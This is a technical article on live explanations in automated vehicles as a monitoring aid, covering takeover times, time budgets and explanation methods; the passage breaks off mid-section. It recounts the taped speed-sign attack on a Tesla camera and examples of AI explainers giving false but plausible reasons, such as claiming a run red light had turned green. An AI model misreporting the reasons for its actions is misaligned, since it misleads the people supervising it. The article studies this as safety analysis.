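# Live explanations as a safety-monitoring tool for backup drivers and passengers of automated vehicles

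## What live explanations are meant to do for the people in the vehicle

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for part or all of a journey. A live explanation is information the vehicle gives the people inside during the drive about what its sensors have detected, what it is doing or will do next, and why. The vehicle gives this information through a display, which can be any screen, voice, light or vibration. Researchers have mostly studied live explanations as a way to make people trust the technology. Safety monitoring is a more demanding use because the people on board are supposed to notice from the explanations that the driving system has gone wrong, and step in.

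In end-to-end driving, one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, which makes its decisions hard to inspect. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) give the example of a car approaching a 35 mph sign on which someone has stuck a piece of black tape. The car's vision system reads the sign as 85, and the dashboard shows "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". A passenger or a backup driver (a person with the duty and the controls to take over) reads the message, realizes the car has misread the sign and presses an emergency stop button.

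The three authors call this an analytical case study. They reasoned about what a person might do, but did not show people that message and count how many pressed the button.

The misreading happened in a real test, in which researchers at the security company McAfee put about two inches of electrical tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the number as 85. This worked in 25 of 43 trials, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). The car's cruise control could take its target speed from road signs, but the driver had to switch it on by double-tapping a lever after the camera had picked up the wrong limit. The car then accelerated towards 85, and the tester braked at about 50. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a newer version of the camera in a 2020 vehicle did not misread the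 taped sign. The real event therefore involved an old driver-assistance feature and an alert driver who knew what was coming. The passenger, the message and the stop button are invented.

### Who has to watch the road

A person's job in the car determines whether they can fairly be asked to catch such an error. Engineers describe that job with a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, created by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021) gives the current definitions.

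The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation* explains that at Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road constantly and stays ready to take control at any moment. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

At Level 3, the system does all the driving within limits on road type, speed and weather. The person in the driver's seat may look away, but must resume driving in good time when the system signals them to. They must also stay receptive to vehicle failures that affect the driving, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. If they do not respond, the system may take a crude measure, such as stopping in its lane.

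A Level 4 vehicle does not need anyone on board to be ready to take over. When it cannot continue, it reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, whether or not anyone on board reacts, so everyone inside can be a passenger.

These levels describe the role that the design gives each party, and people do not always fill their roles. ISO and SAE International give the example of a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. An engineer can therefore conclude from a Level 2 label that somebody has the duty to watch, but not that they are watching.

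Drivers are not expected to watch the road while a Level 3 system is driving, but research on explanations sometimes blurs this distinction. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) groups Level 3 with Levels 1 and 2 as levels at which the driver monitors the road. A monitoring scheme that requires a Level 3 user to check a screen for mistakes returns the supervision work that Level 3 is meant to remove.

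Atakishiyev and colleagues also discuss passengers and backup drivers together. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) distinguish passengers, who have no responsibility for driving, from "auxiliary drivers", who can take part in it. There are two kinds of backup driver, and they differ enough to compare side by side.

| Person | Duty | Preparation | Controls |
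|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Watches the system throughout and takes over when needed | Training from the developer or operator, who also pays for the work | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Supervising owner | Watches the road throughout while their own car steers and controls its speed | An ordinary driving licence | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Passenger | None | None | At most a button that stops the car |

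A test driver often sits in a prototype that its makers intend for Level 4. The prototype still needs someone behind the wheel, although the finished product would not.

Owners who supervise their car's automation seem to be the growing group. Carmakers are spreading hands-free versions of Level 2, while BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Liability is a large part of the reason, because it shifts from the driver at Level 2 to the manufacturer at Level 3.

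Passengers in driverless vehicles have none of the training given to the remote assistants who support those vehicles. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, has published guidance on that training, including assessment after the course and refresher training.

### Explanations, warnings and takeover requests

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as intelligible information, in text, speech or images, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. A live explanation is slightly broader, because it can also simply report what the car has detected. Robotaxi riders already get something similar. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that stops for longer than usual and shows its riders the message "Yielding to pedestrians!" and where the pedestrians are.

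The contents can be written down more exactly. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, represent an explanation as four elements:

I = (s, a, f, t)

Here s is the traffic scene, a is the action the car has chosen, f is the factor that caused the choice, and t is the time the explanation arrives. In the speed-sign case, s is the road with the taped sign, a is accelerating, f is a limit of 85, and t is during the approach to the sign. The error is in f. Speeding up might be proper on a road with a real limit of 85, so someone told only the action cannot tell a malfunction from ordinary driving. If they are also told the cause, they can, provided they know the true limit.

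The same authors connect this to situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Their framework covers the car's action and its cause, but not what the car would do if the scene changed, which they regard as less pressing for users. For monitoring, that order of priority seems reversed, or at least open to question, because a person who wants to stop a bad manoeuvre needs to know about it before it begins.

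A warning, by contrast, signals danger. A takeover request goes further and signals that the human should drive. SAE International's *Automated driving*, a summary of the first edition of the levels, defines a "request to intervene" as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume the driving task. In the handover, the driver first receives the request and takes the wheel and pedals, and then has to carry out whatever manoeuvre the traffic requires.

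An automated vehicle can warn of its own failure, or request a takeover because of one, only if it has detected that something is wrong. In the speed-sign case, the software has registered a false limit of 85 and detected no error, so no alarm sounds. A malfunction that the system does not detect is called a silent failure. A live explanation can still expose it, because the display shows the limit the software has registered, whether or not it is correct. This is the main attraction of the proposal, but the person in the vehicle has to notice the error without help from the system.

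An explanation can also accompany a takeover request. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues point out that a driver who gets a request with no explanation may take over without understanding the hazard, and then drive badly. Their example is a message that gives busy intersections as the reason for the handover. Such explanations are useful, but only for problems the system has already found.

None of these signals changes who is responsible. ISO and SAE International exclude systems that inform or warn the driver from the levels of driving automation because they neither automate the driving nor change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, a better screen does not make a passenger a supervisor or relieve a supervising owner of responsibility.

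Explanations given after the fact serve people outside the vehicle. Omeiza and colleagues use the example of the Molly problem, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it. A record of what the vehicle observed, and which rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. Engineers could likewise use a log of actions paired with explanations to find a misread speed sign a week later, but that would be too late to help the person in the car decide whether to brake.

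### The claim that explanations give control

Atakishiyev and colleagues list five ways explanations might improve safety. Four (to enhance, defend, adapt and comply) concern finding faults, resisting attacks, improving the software and satisfying regulators. The fifth, "explain to control", concerns the people on board. Live explanations "may enable" drivers and passengers to intervene and take control in critical situations.

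The claim about control is rightly hedged. The monitoring proposal draws on a study by Schneider and colleagues, who gave participants feedback through light, sound, images, vibration and text to find out whether it made for a good user experience. A rider can enjoy a display and feel safer with it without catching an error through it, so the study lends little support to the claim.

The paper also sorts explanations by how fast they have to arrive. Feedback within milliseconds suits a sudden obstacle close ahead, where the display might give the reason for an emergency stop. Explanations of what the car perceives, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, can take seconds. Explanations of behaviour, such as the choice of route, can take seconds to minutes. Post-trip explanations can come minutes or years afterwards.

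These times cover only the delivery of a message, and a person still has to read it, think and move. At the fast end of the scale, the explanation of an emergency stop reaches someone who has already felt the brakes, so it can hardly be a means of control. The speed-sign message is among the explanations that can take seconds to deliver. Explanations are most plausible as a means of control in that range and in the next slower one, where the car announces what it will do before doing it.

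### What has to go right

For the person with the stop button to prevent harm, five things have to be true together.

1. The fault shows in the explanation. The figure of 85 reaches the screen because the car is acting on it. If a defective speed sensor had caused the speeding, the screen might have gone on showing a correct limit of 35. And where a language model writes the explanations, it can produce a convincing reason that is false.
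2. The person is attending, either to the display or to the road closely enough that something sends them to the display. A passenger with a phone may be doing neither.
3. The person recognises the fault. An 85 mph limit looks absurd on an ordinary street. But McAfee's laboratory tests also produced stickers that made an image classifier read 35 as 45, and "The speed limit is 45 mph, accelerating" would strike few people as odd unless they had seen the sign or knew the road.
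4. The person has a suitable control. A brake pedal can bring the speed down to 35. An emergency button that halts the car in moving traffic is a blunter remedy, and it may bring a danger of its own.
5. The person acts in time, before the last moment at which intervention still prevents harm.

A live explanation can protect a passenger only if the passenger understands it, sees a reason to stop the car, and has a button or some other means of stopping it.

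### What the display adds to the view outside

Even when all five conditions hold, the explanation helps only with what the person would otherwise have missed or caught too late. People in cars can see out and feel the car speed up. McAfee's researchers told The Register that the driver in their scenario would probably notice the rapid acceleration and brake.

Atakishiyev and colleagues take the opposite view of the same event. They argue that an ordinary person may not understand why the car accelerated, because the change to the sign is so hard to see. A person driving past would almost never notice the tape, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. But Electrek observed that humans would still read the altered sign correctly. A driver who reads 35 and feels the car surge past that speed has reason enough to brake, even without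 knowing the cause.

The Tesla's display already showed the wrong number. The imagined message would link that number to the coming acceleration and perhaps give the supervising owner a little more time to react, if it appears before the car speeds up. This could be useful, but the owner would have to look away from the road to read it.

Live explanations should help more when people cannot see signs of a fault by looking outside. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on faults in sensors, computing and internal communication, which leave no visible cue in the surroundings. If a car fails to detect a cyclist ahead, the ride feels normal until the car should slow down and doesn't. A display of detected objects could reveal the problem sooner, because the cyclist would be missing from it.

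The benefit also depends on who is looking at the display. An owner who is supervising properly already has the road in view and a foot near the brake, so they would learn little from the display in a case like the speed sign. A passenger who has not been watching the road can learn far more from it but is much less able to intervene.

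## Working out which malfunctions a person on board can stop in time

For each malfunction, an engineer can largely determine whether a person on board can act in time by comparing the time budget with the time a person needs to respond. The time budget runs from the first sign of the malfunction to the last moment when intervention can still prevent harm.

### Building a time budget

Take a car that is heading for something in its lane. Let D be the distance to the obstacle when the first sign of the fault appears, v the car's speed, and a the rate at which the car slows once somebody intervenes. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the person has to act before the car gets that close. The time budget T is the time the car takes to cover the rest of the distance:

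T = D/v − v/(2a)

The second term depends on which control the person has. At 50 km/h, a brake pedal that slows the car at 7 m/s² takes 1.0 s off the budget, and a button that stops it gently at 2 m/s² takes off 3.5 s. If two people see the same fault at the same moment, the one with the pedal therefore has 2.5 s more than the one with only the button.

The time a person needs to stop a malfunction is the sum of the times each step takes. The table below illustrates the method with assumed times for the speed-sign case, in which the car misreads a 35 mph limit as 85.

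| Step | In the speed-sign case | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation appears | The software turns its reading of the sign into a message | 0.5 s |
| The person takes it in | They look at the screen and read the message | 1.5 s |
| The person judges it | They compare 85 with the limit they saw or know | 1.0 s |
| The person reaches the control | They move a foot to the brake | 0.7 s |
| The vehicle responds | The brakes start to slow the car | 0.3 s |
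| Total | | 4.0 s |

A spoken version of the message would last about three seconds, twice the reading time assumed in the table, but it would also reach someone not looking at the screen.

A fault can begin long before anyone could know about it. If a camera stopped recognising cyclists an hour ago, the car drives normally until it meets a cyclist. That hour doesn't count as time to intervene, because nobody could have acted during it. A live explanation helps when it makes the first sign of a fault appear earlier, for example by showing the wrong speed limit before the car acts on it.

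Some of the steps can overlap. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) describes a driver's physical, visual and mental preparation as happening at the same time, and any of the three can take the longest. A driver who is eating may know what to do before putting the food down. Adding up the time for each step gives a cautious estimate for someone who already has the road in view, and a more accurate one for a passenger who has to look at the screen first.

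### Two worked examples

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a person needs 2.5 s to notice a hazard and press a control. The car covers 35 m in that time. Hard braking at 7 m/s² then adds 14 m, for a total of 49 m. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would instead add 48 m, for a total of 83 m.

If the hazard is 60 m away when the person could first notice it, the driver who brakes hard stops with 11 m to spare, but the passenger who presses a gentle-stop button equally fast hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. Making the button brake harder would let the car stop in time, but abrupt stops are also hazardous.

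In the speed-sign case there is nothing in the lane to hit. The danger grows with the speed. Assume the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², which adds 10 mph every 3 s and would take it from 35 to 85 mph in about 15 s. How much a message helps depends on when the car reads the sign:

- If the software reads the sign 3 s before the car speeds up (about 47 m earlier), a person who needs the 4 s in the table starts to slow the car at about 38 mph.
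- If the car reads the sign and speeds up at the same moment, the same person starts to slow it at about 48 mph.
- An attentive driver who ignores the screen, feels the surge and brakes after 2.5 s does so at about 43 mph.

An early message therefore gives an attentive driver an advantage of about 5 mph over relying on their own senses, but a late message is worse than none if the driver waits to read it. For a passenger who has not seen the sign, even the late message may be the first usable clue.

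The last moment to intervene depends on what lies ahead. Under hard braking, the car needs about 17 m to stop from 35 mph and about 33 m from 48 mph. The person could safely take ten seconds to decide if the road ahead were empty and straight, but not if there were a bend or a crossing just past the sign.

### How quickly people take over when asked

The examples use guesses about human response times. Most of the evidence on response times comes from studies of takeover requests. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator does something else while the car drives, then takes over when a signal sounds. Researchers usually measure the takeover time from the signal to the first deliberate input, which they define as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way or turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees.

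*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. Only five of the studies used a real car.

The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment in which people saw a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it, which suggests that takeover time partly depends on how much of a hurry people think they are in. Across the whole collection, the mean was 3.95 s when urgency was low and 2.25 s when it was high.

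The most useful results for a designer are comparisons within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
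| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| With a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

A robotaxi passenger is likely to fall into the slower group in several of these comparisons, because they may well be holding a phone and will probably never have had to intervene before. These effects may not be additive, but 2.72 s seems too short an estimate for such a person.

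According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton found a mean takeover time of 2.96 s. For the most common time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s, the mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s, respectively. People respond faster when they have less time. Across studies with budgets from 3 to 30 s, McDonald and colleagues estimate that each extra second of budget adds 0.27 s to the takeover time.

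Reacting faster does not always make up for a shorter time budget. The same review cites several studies in which shorter budgets led to harsher braking and steering, and in some cases to more crashes.

Huang and Pitts compared lead times of 4 s and 7 s. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise the result as a faster reaction but a poorer takeover when the lead time was shorter. The gain in speed was tiny. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists mean takeover times of 1.75 s for the shorter lead time and 1.79 s for the longer, at 97 km/h. Drivers then had about 2.3 s left with the shorter lead time and 5.2 s with the longer. This difference seems a more likely reason for the poorer takeovers than the slightly faster reaction.

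Liang and colleagues recommend a time budget that includes this leftover time as a buffer added to the predicted takeover time. From the budgets that ten earlier studies recommended, they calculate a mean buffer of 6.00 s on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 s. The buffer figure is uncertain because in eight of the eleven studies in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried, so those studies could not show where extra time stops helping. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

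In two simulator studies reported in *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), participants took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which is closer to the situation of a passenger with a button. In one study, 29 people worked on a tablet until a warning appeared 7 s before a collision. On average, they took over in 2.4 s on the easier city roads and 2.9 s on the faster rural ones.

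These averages leave out 18 warnings that participants did not respond to, 15 of which appeared on a screen beside the steering wheel. When the researchers counted each missed warning as the full 7 s, the averages rose to 2.9 s and 3.2 s. In the other study, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 s to take over, with no hazard in sight, and some waited until the time ran out.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment covering 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who were asked to take control 7 s before reaching a crash site at 100 km/h. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster. This is encouraging for live explanations, which are supposed to improve situation awareness, but the experiment did not include any. The drivers also rated much of their own awareness after each takeover, so the result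 does not establish that more information would have made them quicker.

Takeover researchers usually count the time budget up to the moment of collision, including the time the car needs to stop, so their budgets are longer than the T defined above. The 7 s in that experiment correspond to 194 m. The drivers could steer around the crash, and hard braking would have taken 55 m. A passenger with a button that stops the car at 2 m/s² would need 193 m and so would have less than a tenth of a second to decide.

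### The slow responders

Average times are a poor basis for a safety margin. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals can take far longer than the means in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are the outliers in the distribution.

In one experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal distribution, as such data often do, about one driver in twelve would still not have responded after 7 s, the time researchers have most often allowed for a takeover. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers could perhaps have been quicker.

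Trained people may take over much faster. The same review reports 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 s. The people taking over were presumably test drivers watching the road with their hands near the wheel, so it would be unwise to apply their average to a supervising owner, let alone a passenger.

### When the car does not ask

A silent failure comes without a takeover request, so the person needs extra time to discover the problem. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a system that tracks the lane markings incorrectly without detecting the error.

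The 0.58 s in the table above is probably far too low an estimate of the delay added by having no request. Only 34 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 averages came from conditions without a request, and their rules required a clear starting point, such as an event on the road that could prompt a driver to take over. A car braking ahead is conspicuous, but a wrong number on a screen is much less so, and a cyclist missing from a display of detected objects is hardly an event at all.

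In a simple comparison of the 520 averages, times were actually shorter without a request (2.40 s) than with one (2.75 s). This is probably because studies without a request tended to concern Level 2 systems, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about people who have looked away.

Other features of the experiments also flatter the results:

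- Participants know that a takeover is coming. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, each person practised first and then took over nine times, with every request arriving 30 to 60 s into the session. A real silent failure may come after months of uneventful driving, and attention tends to fade over long drives.
- A request interrupts whatever the person is doing. In Gomaa and colleagues' study of warnings, participants kept their eyes on the tablet task for 3.3 s at a stretch on average. If a silent failure begins just after someone looks down, several seconds may pass before they have any chance of seeing it.
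- A request settles the question of whether to act. In a silent failure, the person first has to decide that the car is wrong and they are right. A passenger who suspects an odd manoeuvre may reasonably wait to see whether the car had a good reason for it.
- People who never notice a fault have no takeover time, so they can drop out of the average altogether.

Regulation of Level 3 driving also assumes that the system asks the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, calls this request a "transition demand". Under the version adopted in 2020, if the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 s after the demand before it begins to bring itself to a safe stop. Amendments have since extended the regulation to higher speeds and lane changes, so a developer should take the figure from the text now in force. Ten seconds is longer than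 most of the measured averages, but the period starts only when the system issues the demand, and in a silent failure it issues none.

The 2.5 s in the first worked example is reasonable for a driver who is watching the road and sees an obvious hazard. For anyone else, it is safer for an engineer to start with the slow end of the takeover times and add an allowance for the time needed to discover the fault. That allowance has to come from tests with the particular fault and display, because takeover studies do not provide it.

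### Sorting malfunctions by speed

Some malfunctions take many seconds or even minutes to become dangerous. A car following the wrong speed limit needs time to gather speed. One that takes a wrong route or keeps circling the same block may do little harm beyond delay. The passenger is well placed to notice this because they know where they want to go.

A passenger can also have plenty of time to stop the car from entering a closed road. If they first see the barriers from 100 m away and the car is doing 30 km/h, even a gentle stop at 2 m/s² leaves a time budget of nearly 10 s. But they have to be looking out of the window, or at a message about the route ahead.

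A missed pedestrian leaves far less time. The first thing a person in the car might notice is that it is not slowing down. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² would start about 32 m before the crossing, while hard braking at 7 m/s² has to start at least 14 m before it. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has 18 m, or 1.3 s, to realise that it won't and press the pedal. A gentle-stop button would need 48 m, so a passenger who waits until the car should have started to brake is already 16 m too late to press it.

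The time between the point where comfortable braking should begin and the last point where hard braking can still prevent a collision doubles when the speed doubles. At 100 km/h, a driver approaching a queue of stopped traffic would have 2.6 s, which is just about enough for an attentive driver but not for someone who has to look up first.

A display of detected objects could in theory help here. If the pedestrian should have appeared on the screen when the car was 60 m away, someone who noticed the omission at once would have 3.3 s before hard braking had to start, instead of 1.3 s. But they would have to look at both the road and the screen to notice it. A backup driver who has already seen the pedestrian would do better to cover the brake than to check the screen.

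Sudden swerves leave even less time. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it veers off with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it leaves the lane in about 0.75 s. A slower drift can give somewhat more time. Atakishiyev and colleagues give an example in which Tesla's Autopilot mistakes an exit lane's edge markings for those of its own lane, steers right and wrongly leaves the road. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, a car would cover the 0.85 m in 1.7 s. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel might correct that in time.

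The next table gives estimates for these cases, based on the arithmetic and takeover times above. The estimates assume that backup drivers are watching the road.

| Malfunction | Typical time budget | Test driver | Supervising owner | Passenger with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong route or repeated circling | Minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a sudden stop is rarely the right remedy |
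| Entering a closed road | About 10 s at low speed | Yes | Yes | Often, if they are looking ahead |
| Wrong speed limit | A few seconds or more, depending on the road ahead | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, if the message comes early and the limit looks wrong to them |
| Failing to slow for stopped traffic | About 2.6 s at 100 km/h | Usually | Sometimes | Very unlikely |
| Missed pedestrian | About 1.3 s at 50 km/h | Sometimes, with a foot over the brake | Rarely | No |
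| Sudden swerve | Under 1 s | Rarely, with hands on the wheel | Rarely | No |

Test drivers have more time to intervene than supervising owners because they prepare. A test driver can learn to cover the brake before every crossing instead of waiting to see what the car does. Owners can do this too, but then the automation saves them little work.

For the two fastest malfunctions, protection has to come from the vehicle, for example from an emergency braking system that works independently of the faulty software. A live explanation can help only if the dangerous movement is part of a plan the car can announce, which is not the case when the steering itself fails. If a car announces a lane change 4 s ahead, its driver has time to notice a motorcyclist in the next lane and cancel the manoeuvre.

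## Generating explanations that show when the system is wrong

Extra time to react doesn't help a person whose display shows nothing wrong. Whether a fault appears on the display depends on how the vehicle produces its explanations. It can draw what it has detected and where it plans to go, highlight the parts of the camera image that influenced its decisions, fill in ready-made sentences, or have a language model write the text. These methods use different parts of the driving system, so a fault that is obvious with one method can be missing from another.

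### Read-outs, highlights and ready-made sentences

The most direct method is a read-out, which displays the objects the driving software has detected and the path it has planned. This adds little delay because the software already has these values. A read-out can expose a wrong speed limit, an object that isn't there, or a path into a closed lane. It is worse at showing how the car's speed will change. A path drawn over a crossing looks the same whether or not the car plans to stop there, unless the display also marks the stopping point.

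The value of a read-out also depends on the software's design. In a modular system, as Atakishiyev and colleagues describe it, separate components handle perception and planning, so the screen can show the list of objects the planner used. An end-to-end model has no such list unless engineers train it to produce one as an extra output, and the driving may not depend on that output. The screen could then show a cyclist who had no effect on the planned path.

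A saliency map colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the model's output. Some models produce a similar map, called an attention map, as part of their normal calculations, so it adds almost no delay. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and rerun the model to see how the output changes. If each run takes 30 ms, testing 100 patches in sequence takes 3 s, which is longer than the total time available to respond to many faults.

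In the speed-sign case, a saliency map would probably highlight the sign, which is the right place to look. But the map shows only where the information came from, not that the software misread the 35 as an 85, and a passenger might even find it reassuring.

Engineers can get closer to the cause of a driving decision by editing the image. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which erasing a pedestrian changes the decision from "Stop" to "Go", so the pedestrian was the reason for stopping. If the decision had stayed the same, it would not have depended on the pedestrian. This method is for the laboratory, because someone has to know the pedestrian is there before erasing them.

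To produce ready-made sentences, engineers write a template with a gap for the speed limit and a rule for when to show the sentence. The software then fills in the number, which should take no more than a few milliseconds. Because the number comes straight from the driving software, this method is well suited to exposing a misread sign.

The reason given in the sentence may be less dependable. Suppose a rule displays "Slowing for pedestrian" whenever the car brakes with a pedestrian within 30 m. If the car brakes for a shadow while someone is standing on the pavement, the display shows a plausible but wrong reason for the malfunction. To avoid this, the rule has to refer to the object that triggered the braking, which an end-to-end model may not identify. Rules also produce nothing useful in situations that no engineer anticipated.

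### Text from language models

A vision-language model, which writes text about images, can serve as a separate explainer that processes the camera video but has no access to the driving software. It may describe the scene accurately, but any reason it gives for the car's behaviour is a guess.

Alternatively, the model that drives the car can also write the text. Researchers call such a model a vision-language-action model, and the text it writes before planning a path its reasoning. The most studied examples are in Nvidia's Alpamayo family.

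*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a delay of 99 ms between the camera images and the planned path. Processing the images takes about 20 ms, writing an explanation of some 40 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 70 ms, and planning the path takes 9 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m in 99 ms. The car may already have replaced its plan by the time a person has read the explanation.

The text a driving model writes may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what determined the action. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's path planner uses the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. The planner can therefore rely mainly on the images and motion and give the text little weight.

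The training examples don't ensure faithfulness either. To write explanations for recorded drives, NVIDIA's automatic labelling system first looked for possible causes in 2 seconds of video. It then used the next 6 seconds, including what the car did, to determine which driving decision the explanation should state. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a similar procedure that identifies the manoeuvre from the recorded path and then picks the reason that fits it best. Neither procedure recovers what the driver was thinking. A model trained this way learns to write plausible reasons for good driving, and may well write plausible reasons for bad driving too.

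### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by whether the action and the explanation are correct. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct action** | The car stops at a red light and gives the light as the reason | The car turns right and the explanation gives a reason for turning left |
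| **Incorrect action** | The car runs a red light and the explanation admits that it should have stopped | The car runs a red light and the explanation claims that the light turned green |

An incorrect explanation of a correct action can lead a passenger to stop a car that was driving properly. A monitoring scheme needs the car to explain itself correctly when it acts incorrectly, but the table's example of this is strange, because the vehicle must have detected both the red light and its own failure to stop. Software that can do this in time should brake instead of telling a passenger.

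The speed-sign message doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" misstates the limit but correctly explains the car's acceleration, which the false limit caused. This combination makes the message useful. If the display had shown the correct limit of 35 mph from a map while the car followed the camera's reading of 85, it would have been right about the road but hidden the cause of the fault.

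The worst case is an incorrect action with a false but plausible explanation. For example, a passenger who looks up as the car enters a junction and isn't sure about the light might check it if there were no message. A message that the light has turned green would give them a reason not to check, if they believed it. An absurd explanation would do less harm because it might make them suspicious. Better-written explanations can therefore make a monitoring system more dangerous if they are not also more faithful.

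### The Video-LLaVA test

The red-light example comes from a small test by Atakishiyev and colleagues. They gave Video-LLaVA, an early model for answering questions about videos, six recorded driving scenes lasting between 4 and 12 seconds. In three scenes from real roads, they asked ordinary questions about the car's actions and got correct answers. The other three scenes came from a simulator, and all three answers were wrong:

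- In a scene with no traffic light, a leading question prompted an answer that mentioned a red light.
- When the car was turning right, they asked why it was turning left. The model answered that it was avoiding oncoming traffic.
- When the car drove straight through a red light, they asked why it had kept going. The model answered that the light had turned green.

The first two errors occur only when the question is misleading, so they matter mainly for cars that let passengers ask questions. The third is more worrying for safety monitoring because the car really had kept going, and the model's explanation excused it.

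The researchers chose the scenes and questions by hand, so three errors in six do not show how often such a system would fail on the road. They also paired the ordinary questions with real footage and the difficult ones with simulated footage, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed to the errors. *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) describes an earlier test that avoided this problem by asking a related model, LLaVA, both ordinary and misleading questions about the same five real-world scenes. The model's answers to the ordinary questions seemed correct, but its answers to the misleading ones were not factual.

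Video-LLaVA was not driving the car in any of these scenes. The test shows that a separate explainer can invent a reason, but it does not show whether a model that drives would misreport its own reasons.

### A misread sign and a missed pedestrian

An explainer that uses the driving software's perception also repeats its mistakes. The table lists what each method would probably show for three faults, based on how the methods work.

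| Method | Sign misread as 85 | Pedestrian not detected | Pedestrian detected but ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out | A limit of 85 | An empty crossing | The pedestrian, and no planned stop |
| Saliency map | A highlighted sign | No highlight on the pedestrian | Little or no highlight on the pedestrian |
| Ready-made sentence | A limit of 85 as the reason for accelerating | "Continuing straight" | Possibly "Yielding to pedestrian", if the rule checks only the list of objects |
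| Driving model's text | A limit of 85, if the text mentions the limit | "Keeping lane, road clear" | Possibly a promise to stop |
| Separate explainer's text | Possibly the correct limit, or an invented reason | Possibly the pedestrian | Possibly the pedestrian |

If the system misreads a sign, the display shows a wrong number, which a person can check against the sign outside or against common sense. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because nothing on the display looks wrong. The passenger might read "Keeping lane, road clear" a hundred times a day, and it would be true nearly every time, so only someone looking at the crossing could tell when it was false.

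An explainer with its own image processing may detect a pedestrian that the driving software missed. But "Pedestrian ahead" on the display would suggest to most people that the car was about to slow down, even though the driving software might not have detected anyone. A better design would compare the two systems' detections and brake if either finds a person in the vehicle's path.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) draws attention to the fault in the last column. A driving model can fail because its internal representation lacks evidence of a hazard, or because the evidence is there but doesn't affect the path. Even an accurate display of detected objects won't reveal the second kind of failure. A passenger may see the pedestrian on the screen and relax, although the car isn't going to brake.

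### How often stated reasons match the driving

Since 2025, several groups have measured how well driving models' explanations match their planned paths. NVIDIA scored the match automatically by sorting the text and the path into simple manoeuvres and checking whether they agreed on speed and direction. A small version of Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.62 after training on example explanations.

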